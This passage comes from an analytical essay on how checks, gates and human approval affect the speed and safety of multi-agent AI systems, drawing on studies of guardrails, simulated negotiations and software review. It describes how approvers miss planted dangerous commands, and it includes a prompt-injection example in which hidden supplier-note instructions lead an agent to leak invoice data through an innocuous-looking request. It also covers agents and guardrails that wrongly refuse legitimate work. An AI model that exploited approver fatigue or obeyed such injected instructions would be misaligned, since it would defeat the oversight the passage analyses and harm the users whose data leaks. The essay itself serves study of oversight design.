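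They also argue that agents should stop if the control service fails, since otherwise the constraints would hold only while the service was working. An outage then stops every agent the service governs. If the retailer's checks delay each action by 10 milliseconds, the delays add up to two and a half minutes over a month of 15,000 actions. But a control service that works 99.9% of the time is down for 43 minutes a month, and all ten agents stop during that time.

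A faulty check can have the same effect without any outage. Prifti and colleagues simulated five validators, which judge tasks in their system, and made one of them object to everything. All work stopped, whatever voting rule the other four followed, because any validator could issue an objection that only a person could override. They argue that the design is justified because people notice a stoppage and can trace it to the faulty validator, while a bad action that slips through may go unnoticed.

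### When a check saves more than it costs

Whether a check saves time overall depends on the errors it prevents as well as its own delay. Let q be the share of proposed actions that are forbidden, d the share of those that the check catches, and R the time needed to recover from one that gets through. Let f be the share of permitted actions that the check refuses, F the time needed to put right a false denial, and c the time the check takes. On average, the check saves time if

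qdR > c + (1 − q)fF

At the retailer, 5% of actions are forbidden, recovering from one takes 20 minutes, and reversing a false denial takes five. A check that catches 80% of forbidden actions and refuses 5% of permitted ones prevents an average of 48 seconds of recovery work per action and adds 14 seconds of reversals, so it saves time if it takes less than 34 seconds. The human approver takes 50 seconds, so human approval loses time, but an automated check with the same error rates would save more than half a minute per action.

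The results are less encouraging with Ge's error rates. GPT-4o-mini would still save time, preventing 57 seconds of recovery work per action and causing 35 seconds of reversals. Llama-3.1-8B responds faster, but by less than half a second, and it would lose time overall because it wrongly denies more actions, preventing 59 seconds of recovery work and causing 107 seconds of reversals. If only 1% of actions were forbidden, GPT-4o-mini would also lose time, preventing 11 seconds of work and causing 37 seconds of reversals. Ge calculates that only 7.3% of the model's refusals would be correct at that rate.

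So a reviewer that rarely refuses legitimate work can be worth a longer delay. The company can also reduce F, the loss from each false denial, by making it easier for the agent to continue. Agents often fail to continue unaided. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned guardrails on a coding agent, and 55 of 300 runs lost harmless work that the agent could have completed. According to the paper, the main remaining problem was getting the agent to continue safely after a guardrail fired instead of giving up too early.

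### Repair instead of refusal

The most direct test of a gate that corrects actions is a simulated market in *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026), where one agent tried to sell a product to another. The seller opened at $180 and could not go below $90, the buyer could pay up to $120, and they had ten rounds to agree. The 50 buyers were designed to be difficult, with ten of each of five types: those who invented personal crises to force the price down, tried to get the seller's bank details, slipped in fake system commands, would not say what they wanted, or wasted time.

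In the uncontrolled version, whatever the seller proposed took effect. In the controlled version, software first examined each proposal and could approve, revise, block or escalate it. Escalation in this test triggered a fixed rule that rewrote the proposal, with no person involved. If the seller offered $85, the software changed the offer to $90 and sent it to the buyer at once. Shi and colleagues counted a negotiation as a valid success if it ended in agreement without breaking any constraint. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4.

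| | No control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reached | 94% | 96% |
| Valid success | 12% | 96% |
| Negotiations with a forbidden action carried out | 88% | 0% |
| Average rounds | 5.36 | 2.58 |
| Average time (seconds) | 38.75 | 18.51 |
| Seller's average reward | 26.95 | 18.39 |

The controlled system kept almost twice as many audit records and still finished in less than half the time. Shi and colleagues explain that the uncontrolled seller wasted rounds haggling over prices it could not accept. The gap was much wider per valid deal, with the controlled system taking 19 seconds of negotiation for each one and the uncontrolled system taking 323.

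A second experiment, again with 50 buyers, compared six versions of the seller to find out which part of the control was responsible.

| Version | Negotiations with a forbidden action | Valid success | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% | 6% | 3.08 |
| Rules in the prompt only | 98% | 2% | 3.04 |
| Minimum price enforced, nothing else | 42% | 50% | 3.32 |
| Standard blocking monitor | 0% | 62% | 8.42 |
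| Full control without repair | 0% | 60% | 8.54 |
| Full control with repair | 0% | 94% | 3.08 |

Telling the seller the rules did not help. Blocking prevented every forbidden action, but the negotiations lasted more than eight of their ten rounds and over a third failed. Repair also prevented every forbidden action, and it saved most of the deals that failed under blocking.

The table also shows that the halved negotiation time in the first experiment is not a general effect. Here the seller with repair took 3.08 rounds, the same as the uncontrolled seller and over five fewer than the seller with blocking. The increase in valid deals is much more robust, since it appears in both experiments. Repair therefore greatly improved coordination efficiency even when it did not shorten negotiations.

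Shi and colleagues also compared their system with ToolGuard, which turns a company's policy documents into code that allows or blocks each action. Neither system let a forbidden action through. ToolGuard reached a valid deal in 60% of 50 negotiations, taking 7.4 rounds and 497 seconds on average, while their system with repair succeeded in all 50, averaging 4.4 rounds and 110 seconds. ToolGuard blocked 71 of 74 proposals, and the seller could retry only once after each refusal. ToolGuard might have done better with more retries, and Shi and colleagues do not claim that it is inferior in general.

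### How far the result extends

With other models, the time savings shrank or disappeared. Gemini-3.1's time fell from 76.1 seconds to 69.9. Qwen-3.5's rose from 65.5 seconds to 69.4, because it already settled in 2.44 rounds without control, so there was little negotiation for the software to shorten.

With GPT-5.4, the seller's reward also fell from 26.95 to 18.39 under the control. The reward is the price above $90 minus a small penalty for each round, so the seller earned about $9 less per negotiation. With Qwen-3.5, the reward rose slightly. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of gains that the uncontrolled seller should never have made, but they do not separate those gains from legitimate profit lost because of the control. In markets where the buyer's maximum was close to the seller's minimum, the uncontrolled seller did slightly better even on valid success, because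 the price rule restricted how the controlled seller could bargain. A buyer who worked out the rule might also hold out for exactly $90 every time, but the study did not test this.

The software governed a single seller, so the experiment doesn't show whether correcting one agent's action confuses other agents. At the retailer, for example, changing a refund from $90 to $80 would also affect the customer message and the ledger entry, which other agents handle.

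The biggest limitation is that the right correction was a number the software already had. *LEANGUARD* (2026) gives some idea of how often that happens. Its software looks for a small change that would make a refused tool call comply with policy, and proves that the changed call does comply. It found a repair for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in two milliseconds. It repaired 64 of 65 refused returns, but only 18 of 52 refused flight changes. The usual repair for a return was to send the money to the original payment method. Software could correct that mistake at the retailer too, but changing a value would not fix a refund based on a false claim that the product was faulty.

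Even when a repair exists, telling the agent about it may not get the task done. In *LEANGUARD*, agents recovered from refusals more often when they received feedback, but their recoveries were no more likely to lead to a solved task (72.9% with feedback, 76.5% without). With one model, 43 tasks succeeded only when refusals came without feedback, and 30 only when they came with it. Chance could explain that difference, since each task ran once, and in 35 of the 43 tasks the agent was never refused in the feedback run.

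In work such as programming, where software cannot compute the right answer, a check can send the work back with criticism. Prifti and colleagues tested this on 191 real software bugs, using hidden tests to judge the repairs. An agent with no special instructions fixed 49.7% of the bugs, and a written instruction to keep changes small barely changed that (49.2%). When a separate call to the same model checked each change against the instruction and sent back those that failed, the agent fixed 60.7%. A simpler loop without the study's formal control system fixed about as many (59.7%), so the gain came from checking and retrying. The control system ran in an advisory mode that never stopped a task, so the test doesn't show the benefits or drawbacks of strict enforcement.

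This is evidence that the gate loop makes work more correct, but not that it makes work faster. Across the main runs, between 40% and 90% of tasks needed at least one more attempt, and Prifti and colleagues do not report whether the extra fixes justified the time. A much weaker coding model gained nothing from the loop, and nearly half its tasks ran until they reached the limit on attempts.

Supervision can save computation more directly by cutting out unnecessary work. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) added a supervising agent to a multi-agent system answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Token use fell by about 36% on average, even though the supervisor itself used about 15% as many tokens as the original system. The runs took somewhat longer, a trade-off the retailer might accept for its overnight refund review but probably not while a customer is waiting.

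## The case that the cost depends on the task, the model and the placement of checks

Several of the experiments described so far gave different results with different models. Correcting a seller's offers halved negotiation time with GPT-5.4 but slightly lengthened it with Qwen-3.5. Sending code back with criticism helped a strong coding model but not a weak one. People who think there is no general answer treat this variation as the main finding. They accept that a check saves time when it prevents more work than it adds. But they argue that the model, the task and the stage at which the check comes all affect how often agents make mistakes, how often the check rejects good work and how easily an agent can recover from a rejection, so the same constraint can speed up one group of agents and stop another.

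### Seven governments as workflows

Fei and colleagues provide the clearest example. They turned seven historical governments into workflows for language-model agents and ran them all on the same software with the same three models. Each workflow follows one of four patterns:

- In a pipeline, work passes through a fixed series of agents, and each hands its result to the next. The Qin and Han empires, the Mongol Empire and the Soviet party-state take this form.
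- A gated pipeline adds gates that can refuse the work. The two examples are Tang China and the US federal government.
- In an autonomous cluster, based on Edo Japan, an orchestrator gives parts of the job to agents that work in parallel, and a later stage combines their results.
- In a consensus workflow, based on Athens, one agent makes a proposal and seven others vote on it.

In the Tang workflow, a planner drafts a plan and submits it to a gate named after the Menxia, the department that reviewed government edicts. If the gate approves the plan, six agents representing the six ministries carry it out in parallel, and all six must succeed. If the gate rejects it, the planner revises and resubmits it. An "imperial override" can also take a plan past the gate. A plan that passes on the first review needs about five steps, since the six ministries' work counts as one. Each rejection adds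 two more, one for the revision and one for the new decision. The software ends any task that reaches 32 steps.

The table shows the share of the available score that each workflow earned on PinchBench, the set of 23 office-type tasks mentioned earlier, with the average number of steps per task in brackets.

| Workflow | Gates | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 | 31.1% (1.0) | 21.7% (1.0) | 63.8% (1.0) |
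| Qin-Han | 0 | 79.5% (4.0) | 30.2% (3.8) | 65.3% (4.0) |
| Soviet | 0 | 61.6% (4.6) | 8.7% (4.8) | 63.4% (4.9) |
| Mongol | 0 | 59.3% (5.3) | 67.3% (3.5) | 46.3% (5.1) |
| Tang | 1 | 88.2% (5.9) | 21.6% (26.7) | 27.2% (5.6) |
| US Federal | 5 | 43.0% (6.8) | 13.0% (6.7) | 51.1% (5.2) |
| Edo | 0 | 83.7% (3.0) | 12.3% (3.0) | 87.7% (3.0) |
| Athens | 0 | 68.4% (3.0) | 12.9% (2.0) | 57.9% (2.7) |

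With MiniMax, the Tang workflow did better than any other and averaged 5.9 steps per task, which leaves room for less than one rejection per task on average. With Kimi, the same approval gate rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the step limit without approval. The Tang workflow used about 89,000 tokens per task with Kimi, while the single agent earned the same score with 4,000.

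The gate probably didn't cause most of Kimi's failures, though. Kimi scored zero on 18 tasks when working alone, and four of the five teams without gates scored zero on at least 16. The gate mainly made those failures much more expensive. Kimi could do most of the work, since it earned 67.3% in the Mongol pipeline.

Gemini's result is harder to explain. With Gemini, the Tang workflow earned less than half as much as a single agent, but it took only 5.6 steps per task, so repeated rejections can't be the reason. Something else in the workflow, perhaps the requirement that all six ministries succeed, must have worked badly with Gemini.

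In the US Federal workflow, a refusal at any of the five gates ends the task. This prevents loops but discards work that a revision might have saved. Fei and colleagues attribute the workflow's 12 zero scores with MiniMax to such refusals.

### Gate density and gate loops

Fei and colleagues' results don't support their claim that gate density, the share of stages that are gates, predicts the risk of gate loops. The workflow that looped has a density of 0.17, while the one with a density of 0.56 never looped. The Tang workflow has the same density with every model but looped badly with only one. Looping seems to depend more on what happens to rejected work and whether the model can satisfy the gate.

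A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a refusal sends work back one stage for revision, and each of g gates approves a share a of the submissions it receives. If the attempts are independent, each gate needs an average of 1/a submissions before it approves one. The average number of refusals per task is then

g(1 − a)/a

Five gates that each approve 90% of submissions cause about 0.6 refusals per task, while a single gate that approves 5% causes 19. Refusals rise in proportion to the number of gates, but without limit as the approval rate approaches zero. Real attempts are also not independent, because a model that misunderstands what the gate requires will probably misunderstand it again, so a loop can last longer than the formula predicts.

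Gate density may still be useful for comparing workflows that handle refusals the same way and run on the same model. The experiment could not test this because it had only two gated workflows, and they handle refusals differently. The retailer would learn more by running its own agents against a proposed gate and measuring how often they pass. It could also limit consecutive rejections, which would have ended Kimi's loops at any gate density.

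Gate density also doesn't count oversight that works without gates. The Qin-Han and Edo workflows both have a gate density of zero, but each includes an observer agent that reads the record after every step and can issue a warning or force a decision. They came second and third with MiniMax and took the top two places with Gemini, although the Edo workflow was among the worst with Kimi.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. Fei and colleagues ran each combination of workflow, model and benchmark only once, and with 23 tasks, chance could plausibly move an average score by ten points or more. That is far too little to explain the gaps of 57 to 61 points between the best and worst workflows, but it could change much of the ranking in between. The workflows also differ in their number of agents, roles and written instructions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a gate.

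The gaps between workflows were much smaller on ClaweBench, a set of 104 harder tasks with more steps. The best and worst workflows were 8 to 12 points apart, and the Tang workflow scored within about two points of the single agent with all three models. With Kimi, the US Federal workflow scored 51.5%, slightly more than the single agent's 47.3%. Fei and colleagues suggest that when tasks are hard enough, their difficulty matters more than how the agents are organised. If so, the PinchBench results overstate how much a company's choice of workflow matters, at least for difficult work.

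### The same rules with different models

A gate can only approve work that a model is able to produce, so it matters how well different models follow the same rules. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested this on simulated healthcare administration. They gave agents a written procedure of about 5,200 characters, which covered how to plan and check work and which decisions to leave to people. No gate enforced the procedure. The agents worked on 25 prior-authorisation cases, in which a medical provider asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The table shows how many cases each agent completed correctly.

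| Model | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 32% |
| Kimi 2.7-code | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 16% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 24% | 16% |

The procedure's effect also varied by task. It helped Gemini with prior authorisation but made it much worse at the insurer's job of deciding whether a treatment is justified.

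Qwen3.6, a smaller model, did better with a single extra sentence telling the agent to reread every record it changed and confirm that the change had been saved than with the whole procedure. The agent completed four of 20 cases with this sentence, two with no added instructions and one with the full procedure. A shortened version of the procedure did less harm than the full one, so Johnson and Naimi conclude that the long text took up some of the limited capacity the model needed for the task.

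They traced part of the difference between stronger models to whether a model would override a tool's recommendation. In some cases the tool recommended submitting a request even though the patient's file contained a reason not to. One model overrode the recommendation every time, and another followed it every time, even when the instructions explicitly allowed it to disagree. A company could discover such a habit only by testing the model it planned to use.

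Most of these differences amount to a few cases, and Fable 5's decline to only one. Each agent attempted each case once. The gains for Gemini and Kimi 2.7-code are more convincing, because in both tests five cases changed from failure to success and none changed the other way. The experiment is better evidence that a procedure's effect varies than that it helps or harms any particular model.

### How the task changes the cost of coordination

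Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of the task on a larger scale in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and way of organising agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, agents debate until they reach a consensus. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results before combining them. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but the other agents can message one another.

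| | Turns per task | Coordination overhead | Error amplification | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Coordination overhead is the number of extra turns a team takes, as a percentage of the single agent's turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. The experiments did not compare teams with and without permission limits or human approval, so the 285% figure measures the overhead of coordination, not of governance.

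Centralised teams, in which an orchestrator checks the work, took only 6% more turns than decentralised teams, in which the agents debate it among themselves. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs. A company whose agents already coordinate may therefore add few turns by making one of them responsible for checking. But the centralised teams did not complete more tasks on average than the decentralised ones.

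Kim and colleagues estimated the error amplification figures from the tokens in the agents' records, as a measure of the extra work that failures between agents cause. The figures cannot be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed 53% of the tasks and no team could have failed 17 times as often. When they counted failed tasks, Kim and colleagues found amplification of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The evidence that central checking keeps errors from spreading is therefore much weaker than the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 suggests. In the researchers' statistical model, error amplification also had no significant effect of its own on success.

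The differences between tasks are much larger. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. On PlanCraft, which involves making objects in Minecraft, independent teams lowered the score from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%, and centralised teams lowered it by half. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

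Refunds at the retailer involve both parallel and sequential steps. One agent can look up the order while another reads the returns policy, but sending the money has to wait for both. A check on the lookup may not slow the refund, because the other agent may still be reading the policy, whereas a check on the payment delays the payment and every step after it.

The view that costs depend on circumstances is only useful if someone can predict those costs. Kim and colleagues tried to predict them with a statistical model that combined the language model's capability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. A simpler version with only capability, tools and agents explained 36%, so the coordination measures added almost nothing to the variation explained. The full model was better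 at choosing between designs and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases. However, those cases came from the same six benchmarks used to fit the model, and its predictions of success rates were much less reliable on a benchmark it had not seen.

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. Yang and Shi (2026) tested this rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, using customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, each with a written policy. In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made any changes and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules.

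The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 76% to 48%. The rule correctly predicted losses where the single agent was strong. It also predicted gains in two cases where the single agent succeeded about a third of the time, but the team lost 13 and 22 points in those cases. When Yang and Shi removed the team's token limit in some of the weaker cases, the team at best matched the single agent and typically used 5.5 times as many tokens.

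The policy advisor did not measurably reduce forbidden changes to the database. It could only give advice, and Yang and Shi did not test a version with the power to veto. The team of agents was also seriously handicapped because its orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the database tools. The orchestrator sometimes ordered actions that did not exist, and only about a quarter of its orders went through exactly as written. The experiment shows how much harm a badly informed division of labour can do, but not that a policy gate would have the same effect.

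### Where the checks sit

Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee, in *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, compared three ways of placing checks in a team that answered 50 questions about Wikipedia articles. One agent classified each question, another found an answer and a third summarised it. Under centralised governance, a language model checked only the final answer. Under distributed governance, each agent checked its own output and tried again if it failed. The hybrid version skipped checks when the system was confident that it had found the right information. ("Centralised" here describes the position of the check, whereas for Kim and colleagues it means that an orchestrator directs the work.)

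| | Centralised | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per question (seconds) | 22.0 | 102.4 | 20.9 |
| Task completion (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Relevance of answers (0 to 1) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Transparency (0 to 1) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Distributed checking took more than four times as long as one check at the end and completed almost the same share of the work. But it made the agents' reasoning clearer, which could help someone auditing the record later. The hybrid version was about a second faster than the centralised one. Its slightly lower completion score could easily be due to chance, given so few questions.

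The experiment that Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee present as a comparison of where control is located also varied the number of checks. The distributed version checked after every agent and allowed retries, while the centralised version had a single check. Those additional checks and retries probably account for most of the extra 80 seconds, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an early check is slower than a late one.

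In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept the verification budget fixed and changed only where the checks were placed. To find out where mistakes do the most damage, they introduced faults into more than 100 workflows, for example by altering an agent's instructions, deleting some of what earlier agents had told it or replacing its output. Faults in the last step harmed the final answer most, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle mattered less because later steps often corrected them. Steps that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable.

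Ro and colleagues then placed checks in that order: the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs. The final answers were more accurate than when the same budget was used for evenly spaced or randomly placed checks. For a supplier payment, the retailer would check the payment first, then the reading of the invoice, and then the matching of the invoice to a purchase order, but only if the budget allowed a third check.

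The company would have to adjust this order for actions it can't undo. Ro and colleagues measured whether the final answer was correct. A later step can often repair a wrong intermediate answer, but it can't retrieve money that an agent has already sent. The main agents in their tests ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, and stronger models may make mistakes in different places.

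The value of a check could also vary greatly with the method used, even on similar tasks. A single check by language models made a step take up to 29 times as long and cost up to 53 times as much. More expensive checks did not always give better results, and some made answers less accurate because the reviewers introduced conflicting judgements. A company can therefore put a check in the right place and still lose time by choosing the wrong method.

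### Where the three views disagree

Everyone in this debate can accept that a check has both drawbacks and benefits, but they disagree about three things that experiments have not yet settled.

One open question is whether checks save more rework than they cause. People who think the cost is unavoidable point to delays and false denials, which multiply when gates come in series. Those who think it can be small point to the simulated market, where correcting offers led to far more valid deals. The Tang workflow partly supports both views, since it earned the highest score with MiniMax but looped with Kimi. To settle this, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a given gate, and count the time spent on repairs afterwards. Shi and colleagues came close with a single seller, but Fei and colleagues changed the whole workflow, and Kim and colleagues did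 not test governance.

Another question is whether human approval can be limited to a few actions and still be a real check, with an approver who examines each request properly and is able to refuse it. Suppose software at the retailer settles 57 of the 60 requests that arrive each hour and passes on three. The approver could spend ten minutes on each and still have half the hour free, but would never see a fraudulent claim that looked ordinary, because the software would not pass it on. If the company responds by passing on more requests, they will back up again, and the approver may start to approve them without reading. Whether a workable middle exists depends on how well software can recognise the cases that need a person, and on how carefully people review requests that are nearly always harmless.

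The last question is whether human institutions show that the cost is unavoidable. Intelligence agencies and armies have kept elaborate systems of permission despite strong reasons to act quickly. It may be that no organisation can have control without delay, or the delay may come from human limits that software agents don't share, such as the time it takes to read a file or reach a commander. The workflows of Fei and colleagues don't show which explanation is right, because they borrow only the outline of each government. The Tang results are evidence of how MiniMax, Kimi and Gemini behaved, not of how quickly Tang officials worked.

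## What human approval costs when agents are fast, and what it buys

The retailer's approver takes 50 seconds to decide on a request. A model reviewer takes a few seconds at most, and an automated check takes milliseconds. The extra time is worthwhile only if the approver catches mistakes that the faster checks would miss. Most of the evidence on delays and missed mistakes comes from software development, where agents were widely used early and companies record each proposed change and who approved it.

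### How much review delays software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer proposed 21 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. A colleague would usually review each change before it took effect.

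Across the company, the number of proposed changes rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The company coped by relying more on AI reviewers.

| Share of proposed changes with | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
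| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but there is no sign that people reviewed more changes in detail as the load grew.

Human review also took longer for AI-written changes. They spent about 20% more time between the first human review and the final decision than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, although they needed no more rounds of revision. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received written comments from a person took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to a peak of 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes together, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped careful human review.

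The lighter review had no visible effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after an AI-written change. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or people may never have caught many of them. But reversals reflect only the faults that somebody notices, and a security hole or hard-to-maintain code could take years to cause trouble.

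*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code, and found that AI increased early-stage work far more than finished products. Developers who adopted the full range of AI tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

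Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate that the two have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage that gives them equal weight, the formula is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is the stage's output, A is the work arriving from the stage before and H is human effort, all starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8, as commits did, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited A would raise it by only 26%. (The equal weights are an assumption made for this example.) As in Amdahl's law, the human part sets a ceiling.

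The results are consistent with a human bottleneck but do not prove one. Demirer and colleagues did not measure how long work waited for approval, and they inferred the elasticity from the same pattern it is meant to explain. Developers might also have put more changes into each release, or written code that wasn't worth releasing. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not rise in any, so a shortage of reviewers is unlikely to be the only limit.

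Older evidence supports the same conclusion. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, drew on surveys of software professionals by the DORA research programme, now part of Google. It reported that teams needing approval from a manager or board outside the team delivered software more slowly, and that their changes failed just as often. Teams whose members reviewed one another's work did better. These are correlations in self-reported data from before AI agents were widely used. Fragile systems might lead a company both to require outside approval and to deliver slowly.

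### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output more than the evidence justifies. An approver may accept a wrong proposal even though the screen shows the error, or miss a problem because the system raised no warning. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Sending people fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but automation bias can affect even the first request of the day.

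People can also work hard at oversight and still miss the problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected a coding agent's output, but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

Data on ordinary use come mainly from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A perfect approver would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. A stronger hint of carelessness is that the same users rejected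 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. Software that learned from past approvals could therefore infer preferences that users do not have.

People require approval less often as they gain experience. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports from another Anthropic study that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share passes 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, so they seem to replace approval with monitoring. Monitoring works only if the user notices that something is going wrong, and Anthropic expects it to be much less effective when people supervise several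 agents at once. Reid and colleagues likewise warn that oversight of multi-agent systems can become overloaded before people can intervene.

### How many planted errors approvers catch

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did no harm. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's model reviewer, which it calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

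Anthropic's counts also suggest that the testers would have added little to the model reviewer. The reviewer blocked all but six of the 143 dangerous commands that the testers refused, so using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed, so the commands that the reviewer missed were also harder for people to recognise.

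The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. The model reviewer also did somewhat worse on real incidents. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

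People caught far more in an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). The experiment included actions that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so an approver who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse. At the retailer, a different agent might carry out each step, making the connection between them even harder to see.

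Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, of which half broke the user's instructions. They used one of four displays.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
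| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

More information helped, though it took longer to read. Chance could explain the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two displays.

Even with the shortest description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The most likely reason is that half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of routine ones. Real work is much more like Anthropic's test, so approvers in companies probably catch a smaller share of unsafe requests than the volunteers did.

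At the retailer's rates, either display would take more time than it saved. With 5% of actions forbidden, the short description would save an average of 27 seconds of recovery work per action, but take 16 seconds to read and add 24 seconds of work reversing false denials. The consequence display would save 46 seconds, but take 33 seconds to read and add 40 seconds of reversals. It would be the better of the two only if a forbidden action took more than about 36 minutes to put right, compared with the 20 assumed here, so the extra reading is easier to justify for supplier payments than for small refunds.

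*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers more favorable evidence for individual approval. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Each participant worked under one of three arrangements.

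| Arrangement | Excess actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 |
| A model allows some actions and passes on the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 |
| The person sets standing rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 |

Approving everything took only 22 seconds longer than letting a model sort the actions first. The small difference in protection between those two arrangements could be due to chance, but the gap between individual approval and standing rules is too large for that. The rules did worse mainly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Fatigue is the main argument against approving everything, but a session of 18 actions is too short to show much of it.

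### Workarounds and fewer requests

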